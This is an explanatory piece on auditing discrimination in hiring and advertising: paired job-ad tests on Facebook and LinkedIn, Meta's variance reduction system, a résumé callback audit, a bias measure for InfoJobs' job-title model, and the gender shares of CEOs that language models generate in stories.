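Causal measures of hiring discrimination depend on assumptions about unrecorded factors such as ambition. An auditor who decides what an employer or a website receives needs fewer of these assumptions. If two advertisements ask for similar qualifications, or two résumés list the same ones, a difference in qualifications cannot explain why they get different responses.

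### Paired job advertisements

An employer that advertises on Facebook or LinkedIn chooses an audience and a budget. The platform then decides which members of that audience see the advertisement, and favours people it expects to respond. The campaign group Global Witness tested this in Britain by posting real vacancies on Facebook without selecting an audience by sex. Men made up 96% of the people who saw an advertisement for mechanics, and women made up 95% of those who saw one for nursery nurses. These are raw disparities, not adjusted for qualifications, so Facebook could reply that most trained mechanics are men and that its software was finding qualified people.

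Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, designed a test to rule out this reply. They ran two advertisements at a time, for jobs that have similar requirements but employ different shares of women. Both advertisements targeted the same audience, drawn from North Carolina's voter records to be about half women. They ran each pair three times, with a different set of voters each time.

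| Job | Employer with fewer women | Employer with more women | Skewed trials on Facebook | Skewed trials on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (2%) | Instacart (over 50%) | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (14–19%) | Netflix (35%) | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (18%) | Reeds Jewelers (62%) | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

The percentages for the sales jobs are national figures for car dealers and jewellers. The figure for Domino's comes from a British gender pay gap report.

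Write s₁ and s₂ for the share of women among the people who saw each advertisement. The ideal benchmark would be the share of women among qualified people who were online at the time, but only the platform knows that. The paired design makes it unnecessary. Both advertisements ran at the same time, for the same audience and with similar requirements, so the unknown share is the same for both. If the platform delivers each advertisement in proportion to that share, s₁ and s₂ should be equal apart from chance. The test statistic is

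Z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[ s(1 − s) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

where s is the share of women among everyone who saw either advertisement, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people who saw each. A value beyond 1.96 in either direction counts as a skew.

On Facebook, all nine trials showed a skew that matched the existing workforce. For example, women made up a larger share of the people who saw the Instacart advertisement than of those who saw the Domino's one. The researchers had asked Facebook to find people likely to apply, so Facebook could have attributed the skew to the advertiser's instructions. They ran the pairs again, asking Facebook only to reach as many people as possible. The gaps narrowed, but seven of the nine trials still showed a skew.

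LinkedIn's results are less conclusive than they look in the table. LinkedIn does not report the sex of the people who see an advertisement, so the researchers uploaded only men from half of the state's counties and only women from the other half, then inferred sex from the county. In one set of trials, LinkedIn withheld the county for 31% to 44% of the impressions (the times it showed an advertisement), because it hides counties with very few recipients. In the trial of delivery jobs from that set, women made up 233 of 474 identifiable impressions for Domino's (49%) and 232 of 426 for Instacart (54%). Z is about 1.6, so this does not count as a skew. But with numbers this small, only a gap of more than about 6.5 percentage points would have counted, so the test could easily have missed a smaller skew.

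The single skewed trial on LinkedIn is weak evidence of unfair delivery. Even if a platform delivered every advertisement fairly, nine trials would produce at least one apparent skew about 37% of the time. The paper also describes this result inconsistently. It calls the direction of the skew unexpected, but reports that more women saw the jeweller's advertisement, which is what the researchers had predicted.

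### What the pairs leave out

A paired test detects only differences between two advertisements. If Facebook's software associated driving with men and showed both delivery jobs to an audience that was 80% male, s₁ and s₂ would be equal and the test would miss the skew. The unpaired British test would detect it, but could not distinguish it from the effect of differences in qualifications.

The paired jobs also have to be as similar as the researchers assume. Selling cars may require different knowledge from selling jewellery, and a driver may prefer one company's hours or pay. The software engineering jobs are probably the closest match, and Facebook's delivery was skewed in all six trials of those ads.

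Facebook's best defence is that interest matters as well as qualifications. Its software ranks competing advertisements partly by how likely a user is to click on them. If women are less likely to click on the Domino's advertisement, the advertiser gets fewer applications for its money by showing it to them. But the software predicts interest from past behaviour, which reflects who already does the job, and a woman who never sees the vacancy cannot show interest in it. Predicted interest is thus open to the same objection as a job level assigned by the employer. Imana and colleagues treat predicted interest as separate from qualifications, and note that it is unclear whether American employment law holds the platform or the advertiser responsible.

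### Changes to advertisement delivery since 2021

In 2022 Meta, which owns Facebook, settled a case with the US Justice Department over housing advertisements. It agreed to build a Variance Reduction System, which adjusts bids while an advertisement is running so that the people who see it resemble the audience the advertiser chose. The system measures the difference as

variance = ½ × Σ | group's share of the eligible audience − group's share of the actual audience |

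Both shares are measured in impressions. If women are half of the eligible audience and 35% of the actual one, the variance is 15%. Meta must keep the variance by sex to 10% or less for 91.7% of housing advertisements with at least 1,000 impressions, and the variance by estimated race to 10% or less for 81% of them. According to the Justice Department, court oversight was to run until June 27, 2026.

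This measure does not adjust for qualifications, which is reasonable for housing. For jobs, it would require an advertisement for nurses aimed at the general public to reach men and women in proportion to their numbers in that public, even though most nurses are women. Showing a vacancy to someone who cannot take it does little harm, so an explanatory attribute is less necessary in advertising than in hiring.

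Meta chose to apply the system to job and credit advertisements too. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested it by running the same advertisement with and without a label declaring it a housing advertisement, which switches the system on. In all 18 comparisons by race, the variance was above 10% without the label and below 10% with it. The researchers could not see Meta's figures for the eligible audience, so they estimated them by averaging the audiences of the labelled advertisements. This makes the labelled advertisements look closer to the target than they may have been, but the label did change who saw the advertisements.

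The employment label had much less effect than the housing label. An advertisement for a hair product went to an audience that was 60% to 65% black with no label, 43% to 44% with the housing label, and 55% to 60% with the employment or credit label. The test used an advertisement for one product rather than a job, and measured only race, so it doesn't show how many women now see advertisements for mechanic jobs. The results suggest that Meta applies weaker standards where the settlement does not bind it.

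Even the housing version has drawbacks. Across all 36 comparisons, by race and by sex, switching the system on reduced the number of people reached by an average of 9.8% and raised the cost of reaching them by 12%. In four of six comparisons with the hair product, both groups saw the advertisement less. The settlement also counts impressions instead of people, so in the researchers' example, a platform that shows an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman has a variance of zero.

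The Dutch equality body ruled on February 18, 2025 that Meta's delivery of job advertisements on Facebook was indirect sex discrimination, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta’s policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*. Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) reports that the French rights watchdog reached the same conclusion that October and that Meta rejected its ruling. France gave the company three months to fix the problem. In Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, a lawyer for the Dutch complainants says Meta acknowledged at the hearing that its software uses sex, along with age, interests and location, to determine who sees which advertisements. Meta argued that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it.

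The complaints followed tests that Global Witness ran in both countries, similar to the British ones. The complainants alleged indirect discrimination, so they could start from the raw disparities in those tests and did not need pairs of similar jobs.

### A résumé audit by type of job

A résumé audit gives researchers more control because they write the applicants' qualifications. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (Braun, Bushnell and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit in which researchers sent 36,880 applications from fictitious new graduates to 9,220 vacancies at 4,969 American firms in 2016 and 2017. Each vacancy got four résumés on different days. A computer assigned names at random, such as Colin Schneider for a white man and Darius Jackson for a black man, and chose degrees, internships and skills independently of the names.

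Random assignment ensures that the white applicants in a résumé audit are, on average, no better qualified than the others, so an employer cannot object that the researchers failed to record some difference in qualifications. A wage regression is open to this kind of objection. In the Oracle case, the judge objected that the Labor Department's economist had left out factors that affect pay. Braun and colleagues still use a regression, but mainly to compare résumés sent to the same vacancy, which removes differences between employers.

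About 15% of applications led to a callback, meaning an invitation to interview or some other sign of interest. The rate was 2.1 percentage points lower for black men than for white men, and 1.4 points lower for black women. Hispanic women had no significant gap.

These averages conceal large differences between kinds of job. In management, the gap for black men was 5.1 points, or 28%, so a black man had to send about seven applications to get as many callbacks as a white man got from five. White women, black women and Hispanic men also had significant gaps there. In office and administrative jobs, the gap for black men was only 1.7 points. (The management jobs were open to new graduates, so they were not executive posts.)

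Braun and colleagues suggest that discrimination has more room where employers have to judge applicants subjectively. They calculate a discretion index for each occupation:

E = B / (B + P)

B is high for jobs that involve a lot of analysis and dealing with people, which are hard to judge from a résumé. P is high for routine work, which employers can check against clear standards. The researchers grouped vacancies by their tasks. In a group that combined analytical work with little routine, Black men's callback rate was 3.6 percentage points lower than white men's, a gap equal to 42% of the white men's rate. In another group, where the work was equally analytical but more routine, they found no significant gaps.

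The researchers could randomly assign names to applications, but they could not randomly assign tasks to jobs. Analytical jobs tend to pay more and require more education, and a few common occupations account for much of the pattern. After allowing for this concentration, they found that chance alone would produce a link between tasks and callback gaps at least this strong about 15% of the time. This figure fell to about 4% once they accounted for differences in pay, education and training between occupations. Another large audit, which sent applications to 108 big companies, found that racial gaps were not significantly related to tasks when it compared jobs within the same company. The claim that discretion causes the gaps is therefore much less certain than the claim that the gaps exist.

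The randomly assigned qualifications provide a better test. In jobs with low discretion, white men had a lead of about two points over all the other groups combined. A sales internship reduced that lead by 4.1 points, and programming and data skills reduced it by 3.7. Each reduction is larger than the lead itself, but the estimates are too imprecise to show a reversal. In jobs with high discretion, neither qualification made a noticeable difference to the gap. Only the internship result remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing six qualifications.

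### How people got their qualifications

A résumé audit gives every group the same internships and degrees, so it cannot detect unequal access to them. If black students are less able to afford an unpaid internship, fewer real black applicants will have one, but the audit's fictitious black applicants will have as many as the white ones. An employer that required the internship would appear to treat everyone equally, and so would Duke Power if an auditor had sent it only applicants with diplomas.

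Outside the experiment, census data show that among mid-career college graduates, black men are 9.5 percentage points less likely than white men to hold a job with high discretion. Among those who studied the same subjects as the fictitious applicants, the difference is 7.7 points. Some of this gap may come from rejected applications early in their careers, but it could also reflect later promotions, contacts, or the jobs people chose to apply for. Braun and colleagues do not claim to separate these causes.

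The experiment also measures outcomes only up to the callback. It excludes vacancies that required a licence or long experience and those that used the company's own application form. Because it took place in 2016 and 2017, it provides little evidence about employers that now use language models to read applications.

### Job titles at InfoJobs

Companies can audit their own software with real users' records. InfoJobs, a Spanish recruitment site that handled more than 125 million applications in 2022, uses a language model to assign a standard job title to each job in a candidate's work history. The site uses these titles to run searches, make recommendations and match candidates with vacancies. If the model assigns the wrong title to a woman's previous job, employers may never see her application.

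Quer, Via and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing bias and discrimination in an algorithmic hiring use case*, propose a Granular Bias Measure, which they calculate separately for each job title:

GBM = share of men's entries classified correctly − share of women's entries classified correctly

The job title is the explanatory attribute. The paper gives six examples, including these:

| Job title | Men | Women | Correct for men | Correct for women | GBM in points |
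|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 54 | 45 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Sales agent | 57 | 51 | 96.5% | 88.2% | +8.3 |
| Administrative worker | 118 | 516 | 82.2% | 94.6% | −12.4 |
| Human resources director | 2 | 1 | 50% | 100% | −50 |

The researchers flag any value other than zero as a possible bias, which is far too sensitive a test. The gap of 50 points among directors comes from a single error. Even the gap among sales agents could be due to chance. The gap among administrative workers is too large to plausibly be due to chance, and it runs against men.

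Quer and colleagues report that they found no discrimination by sex. They rely mainly on the true positive rate, which was 99.98% for men and 99.97% for women. But they calculated this rate only for entries to which the model had given the right title, so it measures how often the model was confident enough to use that title and leaves out the cases where it chose the wrong one. According to their tables, the model chose the wrong title for 83 of 12,316 entries by men (0.7%) and 281 of 14,708 by women (1.9%), nearly three times as often.

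That raw disparity may have arisen without bias if women more often hold jobs whose titles are hard to classify, just as women at Berkeley more often applied to departments that were hard to get into. InfoJobs could settle this by publishing the Granular Bias Measure for every title with enough people. The true error rates are probably higher for both sexes, because the researchers could check only entries that exactly matched a title or synonym on their list, and those are presumably the easiest to classify.

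Men and women with the same title may also have described their work differently. Spanish job titles usually have a masculine and a feminine form, such as *administrativo* and *administrativa*, and InfoJobs added both to its list to prevent the model from favouring one. A more direct test would be to change only the gendered ending in a real entry and see whether the model assigns a different title.

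An auditor can use the same method to test a language model that ranks candidates or gives advice about pay. For example, the auditor might ask a model what salary a nurse with six years' experience should request, 200 times for a woman and 200 times for a man, with the wording otherwise identical. If the average answer is $4,000 lower for the woman, differences in experience cannot be the reason. But if the model also lowers its advice for anyone who mentions a career break to raise children, it will on average advise women to ask for less, because more women than men will mention one. The test with identical wording will not show this effect. To find it, the auditor would have to vary the career break as well, and then decide whether it is a legitimate reason to suggest lower pay.

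### When a model invents people

These audits all compare responses to real or fictitious applicants or users whose qualifications the auditor can hold fixed. When a model invents a character, there is no applicant to assess. *Who Should Be Generated?* asked six language models to create a chief executive in the United States, 30 times each. Between 77% and 100% of the characters were women, depending on the model.

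| Possible standard | Women |
|---|---|
| Current US chief executives | 33.0% |
| US population | 49.8% |
| Equal shares for each sex | 50.0% |

All six models produced too many women by any of these standards, so the choice of standard affects only the size of the excess. But a model that made 40% of its chief executives women would have too many by the first standard and too few by the other two.

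Conditioning on occupation would point to 33%, but the paper argues that this figure needs a separate justification. The share of women among real chief executives results from education, hiring and promotion, and may reflect discrimination at each stage. A model that matches this share is accurate about the workforce, but a user who asks for a fictional chief executive has not necessarily asked for an accurate sample. The occupational figure would be appropriate if the user wanted to simulate the workforce or reconstruct a historical one. In the opening example, a simulation of the ten firms' staff should make two of the ten chief executives women, but a short story about one chief executive need not follow that proportion.

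The paper argues for using the population of the country named in the prompt, with every resident given equal weight. It reasons that the prompt names a society, and that leaving some members of that society out of a role needs a justification. The paper acknowledges that this is also a value judgement. Someone who thinks fiction should correct for past exclusion could defend a higher share of women.

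Equal shares are harder to defend when there are more than two categories. Suppose 90% of a country's people belong to one religion and 5% to each of two others. Equal shares would give each religion a third of the characters. If the analyst then split one of the small religions into two denominations, counted as separate categories, its members would go from a third of the characters to half, although the population had not changed.

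To test how much the choice of standard matters, the researchers collected 51,840 outputs from the six models, covering 12 places and six roles. They measured how far the distribution of the characters' race, religion and sexual orientation was from each standard, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Measured against the population, the models' average scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.61. Using equal shares instead changed the score for a given place, role and attribute by an average of 0.28 to 0.36, depending on the model. Some scores rose and others fell. The prompts told the models to state each character's identity, so these results may not describe what the models do without that instruction.
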